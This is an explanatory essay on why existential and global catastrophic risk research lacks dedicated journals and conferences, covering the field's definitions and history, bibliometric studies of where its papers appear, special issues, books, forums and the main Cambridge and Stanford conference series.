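# The lack of dedicated journals and conferences in existential and global catastrophic risk research

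## What catastrophic-risk research is and what journals and conferences do for a field

Catastrophic-risk research is the study of events that could kill a large share of humanity or end its future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. Philosophers, climate scientists, biologists, computer scientists and lawyers study these dangers and publish mostly in the journals of their own disciplines. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found "few, if any" academic journals dedicated to the field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) mapped the literature with citation data and found no clear journal for its full breadth. They recommended new conferences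 and perhaps new journals. How much the gap matters depends on what journals and conferences do for a field and on what kind of field this is.

### Two overlapping definitions

"Existential risk" is the older of the field's two main terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local, or global) and intensity (endurable if the victims can recover, terminal if they cannot). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

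The second half of that definition means that an existential disaster does not have to kill everyone. Bostrom listed four kinds of outcome, and only the "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, a condition beyond present biological limits. A "shriek" is a narrow and undesirable version of posthumanity, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses nearly everything worth valuing. Readers who place no hope in posthumanity have little reason to count a crunch as a catastrophe. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord avoids this difficulty by not specifying what humanity's potential is. He defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long ...", and uses "existential catastrophe" only for the destruction itself.

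Another objection, from *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, is that Bostrom's 2002 definition sets the bar needlessly high. It puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category whenever humanity survives it.

The second term, "global catastrophic risk", overlaps with much of the first. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković brought it to prominence in 2008 with an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which defines it as a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Jehn and colleagues call this the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. Bostrom and Ćirković gave 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses as a rough scale. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which today means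 more than 800 million people. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the recorded count and perhaps 20 million by the upper estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite. The higher figure exceeds the 2008 threshold but is only about a fortieth of the 2016 one. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a stricter definition that requires the loss of a quarter of the population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply.

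Most researchers treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but few global catastrophic risks are existential. Usage is inconsistent, though. Sundaram and Mani describe this nested arrangement in their introduction, then adopt a working definition in which global catastrophes are "less severe" than existential ones and humanity recovers from them, which makes the two categories separate. The nested definition is more useful for describing a single field, but it has to count harm to well-being as well as deaths. A permanent world dictatorship that killed few people would be existential, yet it would not qualify as a global catastrophe if only deaths counted.

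### From warnings to institutes

The modern concern with catastrophic risk began with nuclear weapons. Scientists in Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The magazine first put its Doomsday Clock on the cover in 1947. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat launched the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists in contact at the height of the Cold War. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), the conferences also did background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

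The field's forerunners had both a periodical and a conference series, but neither existed mainly to judge research. The *Bulletin*'s founders wanted to educate the public because they believed public pressure would move politicians, and the Pugwash organisers wanted to reduce the role of nuclear arms in world politics. Research on particular dangers appeared in the journals of the relevant sciences.

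Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the start of a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because Bostrom treated all the threads together instead of one at a time. Bostrom founded the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2011 according to Sundaram and Mani, who work there, and from 2012 according to Beard and Torres. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. Many researchers, particularly at Cambridge, now call the field existential risk studies.

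Beard and Torres divide its history into three waves:

- The first drew its values from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits, and from a form of utilitarianism that aims at the greatest total well-being. Its researchers mostly traced simple causal chains from a trigger to a disaster.
- The second grew with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future because most people who will ever live may live then. It brought money, expected-value calculations and expert surveys.
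- The third came as scholars from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy joined. They look at how hazards interact with weaknesses in global systems, and they share no single ethical theory.

Beard and Torres do not present the waves as rival schools or as stages that replaced one another, and many people have moved between them. Still, disputes over who sets the field's agenda partly follow the divisions between waves. The third wave matters for publishing because it grew by bringing in people from disciplines that already had journals, conferences and ideas of what a good paper looks like.

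### What a journal does

Journals date from 1665, and researchers who study scholarly communication usually credit them with four functions: registration, certification, dissemination and archiving. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, write that registration and certification serve authors, while dissemination (which they call awareness) and archiving serve readers.

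Journals record who found what and when, a function called registration. *Earth System Dynamics*, the geoscience journal that published the review by Jehn and colleagues, printed the dates on which it received the manuscript (2 December 2024), accepted it (April 2025) and published it (July 2025). If another team had released the same analysis in spring 2025, the December date would have established that Jehn and colleagues came first.

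Certification is the signal of quality that a paper gains by passing peer review. Bostrom's 2002 paper, a founding paper of the field, thanks "several anonymous referees", so a reader who had never heard of Bostrom could know that independent people had judged it fit to print. The value of that signal depends on who the reviewers are. Roosendaal and colleagues describe review as a negotiation over how strong a claim an author may make, and they insist that no neutral body could conduct it, because the journal's reputation and community supply the standard. Bostrom's paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and its reference list gives the same web address for the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The community that certified the paper was therefore very likely close to its outlook. This doesn't count against the paper's content, but a climate scientist or an epidemiologist would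 have had little reason to give its peer review the same weight as review in their own discipline.

Journals disseminate research to the people who want it. In 1983 *Science* published a study by the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues on nuclear winter, the darkness and cold that soot from burning cities could cause. Sagan also wanted politicians and the public to hear of it, so he wrote a cover story for the popular magazine *Parade* before the study came out. Journals also filter research, sparing readers most of what they would otherwise have to sift through. As Roosendaal and colleagues put it, "Authors want to publish more, readers want to read less".

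Archiving keeps research findable, and institutions other than the journal can do it. Oxford's online repository added a copy of Bostrom's paper in March 2008, six years after publication, and lists its volume number and peer-review status.

Priem and Hemminger (2012), in *Decoupling the scholarly journal*, argue that the four functions of a journal are bundled only by habit. Separate services could supply them, with a repository storing the paper, an outside agency reviewing it and a search engine spreading it. If they are right, a field could lose very little by not having its own journal. Their evidence is mixed. They looked at six "overlay" journals, which review papers stored in an outside repository, and five had returned to ordinary publishing. *PLoS One*, which they count as a success, split certification between referees, who judge only whether the methods are sound, and readers,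 who judge a paper's importance after publication.

The split between soundness and importance matters for catastrophic-risk research. An atmospheric scientist refereeing for a climate journal can tell whether a model of soot in the stratosphere is sound, but rarely has to consider whether the result should change anyone's view of the chances of human extinction. Beard and Torres report a related point from the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who calls some risks "epistemically neat" because it is obvious which discipline should study them, as with an asteroid impact. She considers soil loss and overpopulation messy because they need several disciplines at once, and argues that research centres are poorly set up for that. Journals with referees from a single discipline presumably have the same trouble, though Kuhlemann's argument is about research centres and their funding.

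*Tracing and locating the scholarly journal* (2026), an essay on the librarians' blog libfocus, lists more than four functions, including professional rewards and the creation of scholarly communities. Priem and Hemminger leave rewards out because, they argue, universities, funders and colleagues give them and the journal only supports the process. The distinction may not matter much to someone seeking a post, since those who give the rewards look at where a candidate has published. The claim about community is more relevant here, because a journal's regular readers come to share a vocabulary and a sense of which questions are open, and a repository does not obviously produce that.

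### What a conference adds

A conference lets people criticise work while its author can still easily change it. For example, Bostrom presented an early version of the 2002 paper in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. He then put an expanded draft online and asked for comments. The Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* records this and mentions that the draft might become a white paper for the institute. The paper could easily have stayed in the grey literature, the reports, working papers and forum posts that never go through a journal or an academic press. In the published version, Bostrom thanks the Palo Alto audience as well as the referees.

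Who attends a conference also matters. Bostrom's published paper ranks the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly by probability, and puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. Perhaps he would have chosen the same order after a meeting of virologists, but authors learn from the objections they hear, and specialists tend to raise objections from their own field.

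Conferences also lead to collaborations. After the nuclear winter study, Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich organised a two-day conference and co-wrote a book, *The Cold and the Dark* (1984), on the long-term biological effects of nuclear war. Astronomers and ecologists do not normally read the same journals, so a joint meeting was a sensible way to combine their knowledge in one book.

The third contribution is recruitment, which is the hardest to document. At meetings, students learn that a field exists, who works in it and who is hiring, and senior people see how newcomers handle questions. Meetings should matter more for recruitment where there are few institutes. Jehn and colleagues note that the field's main organisations are mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to start working on these topics. An open conference could help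 those people enter the field if they can get to it.

### What makes a venue focal

A focal venue is a journal or conference that most people in a field read, submit to or attend because the others do. A venue can suit a field without being focal. Suppose a hundred researchers spread their papers evenly over twenty good journals. Each journal then carries about a twentieth of the work, and anyone who follows only one or two sees little of the field. All hundred might gain by settling on one journal, but a researcher who moves there alone gains nothing and may lose the readers and prestige that the old journal offered. Publication can therefore stay scattered even if everyone dislikes it.

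A dedicated venue and a focal venue are therefore different things. A new journal for catastrophic-risk research will stay marginal if authors doubt that their colleagues will read it, and a broad journal can become focal for the field without naming the field in its title. A new journal would also have a fairly small supply of papers, since Jehn and colleagues count only around 150 new documents a year, some of which mention these risks in passing, and it would have to turn papers down to earn a reputation.

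Catastrophic-risk research seems to have adequate registration and archiving, since any competent journal or repository can date a paper and keep it. It may lack certification by people who can judge a paper's bearing on catastrophe, dissemination across disciplines, early criticism from outside an author's specialty, and community-building. Institutes, online forums and the journals of other disciplines already do part of this work, so the absence of a dedicated journal does not by itself show that any of these functions is missing.

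## Where catastrophic-risk research is published

Finding out where catastrophic-risk research is published requires searching a database for the field's terms and deciding which results belong. Jehn and colleagues did this in detail for their July 2025 review. Sundaram and Mani ran a quicker search for a report released two months earlier, and called their analysis "crude". The two searches returned very different totals but identified the same countries.

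### Sorting documents by what they cite

On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue about as broad as the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. It returned 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant because people also use "existential risk" for a threat to an industry or to one person's life.

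To separate the relevant documents from the rest, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same sources. They divided the weight of each shared source by the number of documents in the dataset that cite it. A study that four documents cite adds 1/4 to the link between two of them, while a work that 400 documents cite adds 1/400. Without this step, the founding texts that many authors cite for a definition would have outweighed the other shared sources.

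The program VOSviewer then sorted the documents into clusters, whose members have more links with each other than with documents in other clusters. The team excluded documents that shared no references with the main group (roughly half of the original results), documents with only very weak links to it, and clusters of five documents or fewer.

Each of the nine authors then looked through the titles and abstracts and wrote a short description of every cluster, before the group agreed on names. They dropped eight clusters that a majority considered irrelevant, including some where "existential risk" referred to an illness. After reading the main documents more closely, they dropped three more that contained very few relevant texts. This left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents, a little under a third of those the search had returned.

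In a report published alongside the preprint by Jehn and colleagues, an anonymous referee called the methods solid but doubted that another team would get exactly the same results, since so much depends on the researchers' own reading. That seems right, though a different set of judges would probably find similar growth in the literature and a similar share of American authors. They might draw the borders of the field differently. For example, Jehn and colleagues kept a cluster on transhumanism because many of its documents discuss human extinction or AI, even though they grant that the topic does not bear directly on understanding or managing catastrophic risks.

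Artificial intelligence accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change comes second. The "Foundations" cluster covers definitions, classifications and arguments about obligations to future generations. "Global resilience and food security" is largely about feeding people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The remaining clusters are governance, pandemics, transhumanism, risk management and mitigation, reasoning and risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

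### Growth and geography

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. That total includes some irrelevant documents, but Jehn and colleagues found the same trend in an earlier, hand-checked bibliography. The one clear dip came in 2020, when output on pandemics rose and output on everything else fell or did not change, most likely because people who normally work on other risks turned to COVID-19.

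Some of the growth may be relabelling. "Global catastrophic risk" came into general use only after 2008, so a food scientist or lawyer who adopted the phrase in 2018 for work they were already doing would look like a newcomer to the field. Nobody has measured how common this is.

The mix of subjects changed along with the volume. Until about 2010, most documents fell into the Foundations and Governance clusters, and a single journal of philosophy and policy could have published them all. Work on food security began to appear around 2015. Since then, AI has accounted for a large share of the literature, and the rest has been spread fairly evenly across the other subjects. If the clusters were equal in size, each would now gain about fifteen documents a year.

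Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications in Jehn and colleagues' dataset. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and the vast majority of authors work in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus and Web of Science for English-language literature up to 2024. Scopus returned 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science returned 244 and 76. The two Scopus searches therefore found at most 586 documents, about a sixth of the OpenAlex figure. Most of the gap is presumably because a full-text search picks up every document that uses the phrase even once in passing. Sundaram is also an author of the larger review, so the two counts don't come from independent teams, though they use different databases.

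Sundaram and Mani attribute 64.8% of the literature to the United States and the United Kingdom, 38.8% to other European countries, 3.6% to southern and southeast Asia, 3.4% to South America and 1.1% to Africa. These shares add up to 111.7%, even without Canada, Australia, China and Japan. Sundaram and Mani do not explain why, but the most likely reason is that Scopus counts a paper once for every country its authors work in, so a paper by colleagues in London, Berlin and Nairobi adds to three totals. If so, the 64.8% is probably a little too high, because it would include papers with both American and British authors twice.

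The African share amounts to about six documents. The true number may be higher, because both teams searched for English phrases and would have missed a study in French or Portuguese without an English abstract. Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their own appendix lists a graduate school at Kyoto University and a centre at Peking University among the institutes mainly dedicated to them. The research is concentrated in two countries, though the exact degree is uncertain.

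### What a phrase search misses and wrongly includes

Researchers who study one danger in detail often have no reason to use the general terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". One of Jehn's papers, on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, uses neither term, so Jehn and colleagues did not find it in their own literature search. They also missed most research on nuclear winter, which has its own community and began before these terms were in use. Much of what they found is high-level work about the field and its concepts.

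Because the search favours general discussions, it overstates the importance of the journals that print them and understates the importance of the specialist journals that publish technical work. The literature is therefore probably more scattered than it appears in the search results.

Other documents are missing for technical reasons. The dataset contains hardly any research on which people or groups might deliberately cause a catastrophe, perhaps because the key phrases were absent from the titles and abstracts and OpenAlex had no full text to search. OpenAlex also misses newspaper articles and blogs that lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to scholarly documents. This is why the dataset lacks a BBC article by Luke Kemp, a co-author of the review, on the people who might cause a catastrophe.

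Sundaram and Mani write that much of the field's output is in reports, on forums or in Google Documents that circulate informally, rather than in journals, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The evidence is stronger for AI. In a 2022 study cited by Jehn and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues gathered AI alignment research from many kinds of source and found that only a small fraction had appeared through ordinary academic channels. If that still holds, the map leaves out more research from its largest cluster, AI, than from any other.

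Searches also return irrelevant papers. This happens more with "existential risk" than with "global catastrophic risk", which almost always carries its technical meaning. Requiring that the risk concern humanity as a whole doesn't solve the problem, because that brings in a vast theological literature on the apocalypse. The dataset of Jehn and colleagues contains work on Buddhism and effective altruism because the communities overlap. They recommend that researchers call the field "global catastrophic risk", largely because this makes the work easier to find.

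### Where the papers go

Two journals stand out across the whole dataset. *Futures* covers futures studies, the discipline that examines possible and preferable futures, and *AI & Society* covers the social effects of artificial intelligence. Neither looks like the field's main journal once the figures are broken down by subject. Jehn and colleagues report that *Futures* features only in the Foundations cluster and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk, so neither features in the other seven clusters.

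"Only" must refer to the most common journals in each cluster, because it is not true of every paper. For example, the review's discussion of climate change includes a 2018 paper on ecosystem collapse by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, which appeared in *Futures*. Still, the papers that the review singles out generally fit the pattern. Its Foundations section covers a scheme for classifying catastrophes, an evaluation of ways to estimate their probability, and an assessment of how far climate change contributes to them, all from *Futures*. The AI section includes a model from *AI & Society* in which rival teams cut corners on safety to finish first.

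Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is one of the two most prolific authors in the dataset, and his publications illustrate the scatter. Jehn and colleagues cite at least seven works that Baum wrote alone or with others. These works appeared in *Futures*, *Natural Hazards*, *Ecological Economics*, *Environment Systems and Decisions* (twice), *Foresight*, and the proceedings of a colloquium in Los Angeles.

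Sundaram and Mani cite work from an even wider range of journals. *Nature Communications* published the argument that moderate volcanic eruptions near critical infrastructure could cause a global catastrophe. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published an article on whether treatments for ageing would make catastrophes more likely. *Risk Analysis* published a proposal that international policymakers should take existential risk more seriously.

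Publishing in a host discipline has advantages besides expert referees. A paper in *Nature Communications* reaches many people who have never heard of existential risk studies. A subject with strong host journals can also define its concepts well. The term "global catastrophic biological risk" comes from a 2017 article in *Health Security*, and Sundaram and Mani call its definition perhaps the most developed in the field. They credit the maturity of biosecurity and public health, which had theories, practitioners and institutions long before the term existed. A journal for the whole field could not easily have supplied these.

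### Journals that come close

Jehn and colleagues name *Futures* as the closest thing the field has to a journal, and Sundaram and Mani likewise point to futures studies. *Futures* has a very broad scope, is paywalled, and is published by Elsevier, which many scientists dislike. The broad scope is the main drawback for the field, because the editors have to serve everyone who thinks systematically about the future, and catastrophe is only part of that.

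Other journals have related titles but do not focus on the field. *Apocalyptica*, from a research centre for apocalyptic studies in Heidelberg, covers the end of the world mainly through the humanities. *Journal of Catastrophe Risk and Resilience* is for people who model losses from storms, floods and earthquakes, many of whom work in insurance. *Journal of Disaster Studies* covers disasters of any size, nearly all of which are far smaller than a global catastrophe. Each might accept some papers from the field, but none would be an obvious place for both a paper on engineered pandemics and one on the ethics of extinction.

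*Cambridge Prisms: Extinction* covers the extinction of species in general, and in 2025 it published Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the ways humans might die out. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged the danger from volcanoes, asteroids and space weather to be low, and found more uncertainty, and so more reason to act, about human-made risks such as engineered pathogens and AI. The journal suits papers on human extinction well, but would be much less suitable for papers on catastrophes that humanity survives.

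No journal covering the whole field seems to have started between the July 2025 review and December 2026. The AI alignment journal that began inviting papers in September 2026 covers part of one of the ten subjects.

### Special issues

A special issue is an issue of an existing journal that guest editors devote to one theme. Since 2018, at least five journals have published special issues on catastrophic or existential risk, and each journal briefly filled the role of a dedicated one.

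The Cambridge centre, usually called CSER, organised the 2018 special issue of *Futures*. It contains fourteen articles and an editorial by Adrian Currie, and many of the papers began as talks at the centre's first conference on catastrophic risk, in 2016. The topics range widely, from preventing supervolcanic eruptions to representing future generations in British policymaking. Sundaram and Mani say that one article, a typology of vulnerabilities by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, influenced many later authors, and they treat another, on classifying risks by the critical systems they damage, as a step forward in the field.

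No title in the issue mentions artificial intelligence, nuclear war or pandemics. Guest editors can choose only from the papers they receive, and when an issue comes out of a conference, those papers depend a good deal on who attended. The talks also took about two years to be published.

An issue of *Foresight* followed in March 2019. According to Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest Editorial*, it grew out of a two-month programme of daily seminars in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2017, and ten papers passed peer review. They credited the programme with building a community and giving momentum to further work, but wrote that the study of existential risk was not yet an academic discipline in its own right. Six years later Jehn and colleagues called it "firmly established as a research field", based on the number and range of its documents. Both statements can be true, since a field can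 produce 150 documents a year and still lack the journals, degrees and departments that usually make a discipline.

The Monist, a philosophy journal that dates from 1888 and devotes every issue to a theme, published an issue on existential risk in April 2024. The editors wanted to clarify what existential risk is, whether people should be concerned about extinction, and what they should do about it. Contributors included CSER's SJ Beard, on moral concern for future well-being, and former CSER member Alex McLaughlin, on climate change and justice in imperfect conditions. Publication in The Monist is about as strong a certification as philosophy offers. But other issues of the same volume were about W. E. B. Du Bois and democracy, African moral philosophy, and Nietzsche, and the journal has no standing commitment to any of these subjects. Anyone who wants a theme to return has to propose a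 new issue to the editor.

*Intergenerational Justice Review* found the papers for its special issue through an essay prize worth €10,000 a year. The issue contains two articles and two book reviews (Tremmel, Beer and Rutsche 2023, *Brand-new*). Johannes Kattan argues for a sharper line between extinction risks and other existential risks. Marina Morena examines how longtermist theory adds up the interests of individuals, and considers it implicitly biased against people alive today. The editors found Ord's reference to humanity's potential too open, since European thinkers 800 years ago would have described that potential quite differently. They prefer to call a risk existential when it could break down human-made systems so badly that survivors barely meet their basic needs. Their definition is reasonable, but it is unlikely to change how the rest of the field uses the word because it appeared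 in a small journal's special issue.

The most recent example is *Existential Threats and Other Disasters*, a special issue of the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, which published Bostrom's 2002 paper under an earlier name. The issue came out in March 2025, only ten months after the conference in Budva, Montenegro, that it grew out of. The Center for the Study of Bioethics lists ten articles, on subjects ranging from the attention-grabbing threat of extinction by AI to low birth rates and the artificial placenta. Between them, five of the six guest editors wrote or co-wrote four of the articles. This is fairly common in special issues, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the peer review of those four.

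Excluding *The Monist*, the issues contain about 36 articles published over seven years, roughly a quarter of what the field now produces in one year. In a special issue, people who know the subject assess the papers, and the conferences and seminars behind these issues provide early criticism. But special issues leave long periods with nowhere to submit. Someone who finished a general paper on catastrophic risk in 2020, for example, had just missed two special issues and would have waited years for another. Special issues are also hard to find later among a journal's other volumes. Five years on, a student would need to know to look for volume 102 of *Futures*.

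The review by Jehn and colleagues appeared in a special issue of *Earth System Dynamics* on the Earth's resilience in the Anthropocene, rather than one on catastrophic risk.

### Books

Books are the closest thing the field has to shared reading. Jehn and colleagues found that the most prominent works, by citations and by OpenAlex's measure of relevance, were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. Three of these four works are books, and only the 2008 volume is a collection by many authors.

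Edited volumes are closer to journals than single-author books, which can give a field its vocabulary but don't take submissions from others. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), edited by Beard and Tom Hobson, runs to 718 pages and is free to read online. It gathers work by people in and around the Cambridge centre, some of it previously published. It includes the volcano paper from *Nature Communications* and a bibliography of the field, first published in 2020, that Gorm Shackelford and many co-authors compiled with the help of volunteers and machine learning. As a journal would, the anthology puts a study of eruptions alongside a study of literature searches for readers interested in both.

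The anthology presents the thinking of one research community, and its stated purpose is to highlight the new academic paradigms that community has developed. Researchers outside that community would have had little chance to submit a paper. Anthologies also do not appear regularly, so work from 2025 will have to wait for another volume, if there is one.

Bibliometric maps also tend to miss books. Jehn and colleagues checked the half of their results that had no link to the main group and found that most of the relevant ones belonged with the Foundations cluster. Many were books, including *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), an introduction to the whole field and the companion to the anthology. Some of these works were left out because their reference lists are wrong or missing in OpenAlex. Counting shared references is therefore likely to undervalue the formats that do most to unify the field.

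### Reports and forums

Reports from foundations and institutes cover the field more broadly than most journals do. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) has chapters on climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids, by specialists such as the earth scientist Johan Rockström. Biodiversity collapse and asteroids barely feature in the dataset of Jehn and colleagues. However, the foundation chooses the subjects and authors and publishes the report to argue for better global governance, so readers have to judge the chapters by the standing of the people who wrote them.

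One of the field's two surveys, the review by Sundaram and Mani, is also available from Cambridge's repository rather than from a journal. The repository gives it a permanent address and a free licence, which covers archiving and registration. Sundaram and Mani thank nine people for their support in drafting it. Their criticism is useful, but a reader cannot tell how rigorous it was.

Researchers in the field hold their day-to-day discussions on online forums. The AI Alignment Forum carries much of the technical work on advanced AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum accepts posts on every kind of catastrophe. Anyone can read these forums, and comments arrive within hours or days. The review by Jehn and colleagues, by contrast, spent more than seven months at its journal, and the first referee's report took five weeks to arrive.

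Jehn posted a summary of Jehn and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, and an exchange in the comments illustrates the forum's strengths and weaknesses. A reader named Vasco asked whether the literature contained detailed estimates of the chance of losing a given fraction of the world's population. Jehn knew of none in peer-reviewed research and suggested a forecasting site. Vasco did not trust such forecasts for extreme events and personally estimated the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, roughly 840,000 times lower than the figure Vasco attributed to Ord.

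A difference that large on a question central to the field deserves an article and a reply, but it got only a few lines in the thread. No referee checked the model behind the estimate, and scholarly search engines do not cover the forum, so a nuclear specialist who could find the mistake, whichever side made it, is unlikely to see the thread.

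## Where the field's conferences are held and who can attend

Two conference series, one at Cambridge in England and the other at Stanford in California, invite people from all areas of catastrophic-risk research. The remaining dedicated meetings are mostly in continental Europe, and some cover a single risk. In the table, the second price is for students, and a dash means unknown.

| Meeting | Date and place | Organiser | Price | Size | Online access |
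|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg workshop | 7–8 September 2017 | Two Gothenburg universities | – | About 80 | Videos afterwards |
| Cambridge conference | 17–18 April 2018, Jesus College | CSER | By invitation | About 80 | Videos afterwards |
| Cambridge conference | 19–21 April 2022, Jesus College | CSER | Free online | In-person places full | Open to anyone |
| Stanford conference | 20–22 April 2023 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Free | More than 40 speakers | Yes |
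| Budva conference | 30–31 May 2024, Montenegro | Center for the Study of Bioethics and partners | From €650 / €350 | – | – |
| Cambridge conference | 17–18 September 2024 | CSER | – | Sold out | In person |
| Stanford symposium | 4 April 2025 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Free | 180 places | Live stream |
| Leuven conference on AI | 26–28 May 2025, Belgium | KU Leuven | – | – | – |
| Stanford symposium | 3 April 2026 | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | In-person places full | Yes |
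| Paris conference | 11–12 June 2026, Reid Hall | Center for the Study of Bioethics and partners | €650–2,000 / €350–1,000 | – | – |
| Leuven conference on AI | 23–24 June 2026, Belgium | KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute | – | – | – |
| Cambridge conference | 17–18 September 2026, Magdalene College | CSER | £120 / £60 | – | – |

### Cambridge

CSER, the Cambridge centre, has run its conference every two years since 2016. The first took place in person at Clare College, according to PreventionWeb's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016*. It covered AI, damage to the climate and ecosystems, and bioengineering, with one day on each, according to CSER's list of past conferences.

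The 2018 meeting was by invitation. A guest wrote in *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018) that CSER had invited around eighty people and that the discussion was deep and open. Researchers unknown to the organisers presumably received no invitation, though they could watch the videos later.

In 2022 CSER made its conference much easier to attend. *Free to attend* (2022), the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, promised anyone online access to every panel, lecture and short talk, with discussion on Discord. The venue was already full when a reader asked about attending in person. However, of the 23 speakers with a profile in the CSER booklet, 12 worked at the centre, had co-founded it or were affiliated with it. Most people from elsewhere spoke in the 24 seven-minute "lightning talks".

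The 2024 edition was nearly the reverse. It was held in person and tickets sold out, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024*, but the centre had invited submissions for each of the five main sessions. Only two of the 25 talks in those sessions came from CSER. Five came from people at organisations based in or devoted to Latin America or Africa, a far larger share than either region has of the published literature. The speakers included Tanja Hichert of Stellenbosch University, who discussed what an African perspective adds to the study of existential risk, and a speaker from Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. An official of the African Union's development agency co-chaired the session on intergovernmental governance. Asia was less visible, with one of the thirty posters coming from Delhi and one from Kyoto.

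A programme lists people's affiliations, not where they travelled from, so some of the five may already have been living in Europe. Even so, an open call for talks seems to have had more effect on who spoke than the open video link did in 2022.

CSER chose governance as the focus of its 2026 conference. The University of Cambridge's booking page, *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026*, advertised an optional formal dinner and sessions on climate breakdown, AI and health security. C2D3's call for posters, *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, also offered every successful applicant a five-minute talk. The call included an open session for work on any catastrophic risk, which is useful to people whose subject was not on that year's list.

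No recording or written account of the discussions seems to have appeared in the eleven weeks since, so people who were not at Magdalene College know what the organisers planned but very little about what participants argued.

### Stanford

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative held its third annual conference in April 2023. Its *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* describes a meeting that was free for everyone, with more than forty speakers and panellists besides the keynotes. Luke Kemp came from Cambridge to give a keynote, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney gave one by video. On the last morning, remote participants presented to the people in the room.

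Attending in person was harder. The organisers reviewed each request and gave some preference to people who had worked on several kinds of risk, because the theme was how risks interact. They automatically considered rejected applicants for online places.

A 2024 conference followed and produced a volume, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. Since then the event has been a more local, one-day symposium. CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, advertised experts "from across the Bay Area" in its advance notice for 2026, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. The programme lists 18 people, and every affiliation given is American. Eleven of the 18 are at Stanford or the University of California, Berkeley, counting the Hoover Institution as part of Stanford.

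The symposium still covers nuclear weapons, AI, energy and biodefence in one day, and students could show posters at lunch. But a visitor from abroad would have met Californian colleagues rather than researchers from across the field. Only the Cambridge series now regularly draws speakers from several continents to discuss every kind of catastrophe.

### Meetings elsewhere in Europe

The 2017 Gothenburg programme lasted far longer than any of these. Anders Sandberg of Oxford was its scientific leader, and Häggström and Rhodes report that participants came from a broad range of disciplines. It opened with a two-day workshop for about eighty people, with registration open to anyone. The invitation-only meeting in Cambridge seven months later was the same size. The visiting researchers then stayed for daily seminars. People who see each other every day for weeks can rework an argument and bring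 it back, whereas a two-day conference allows one round of objections and replies.

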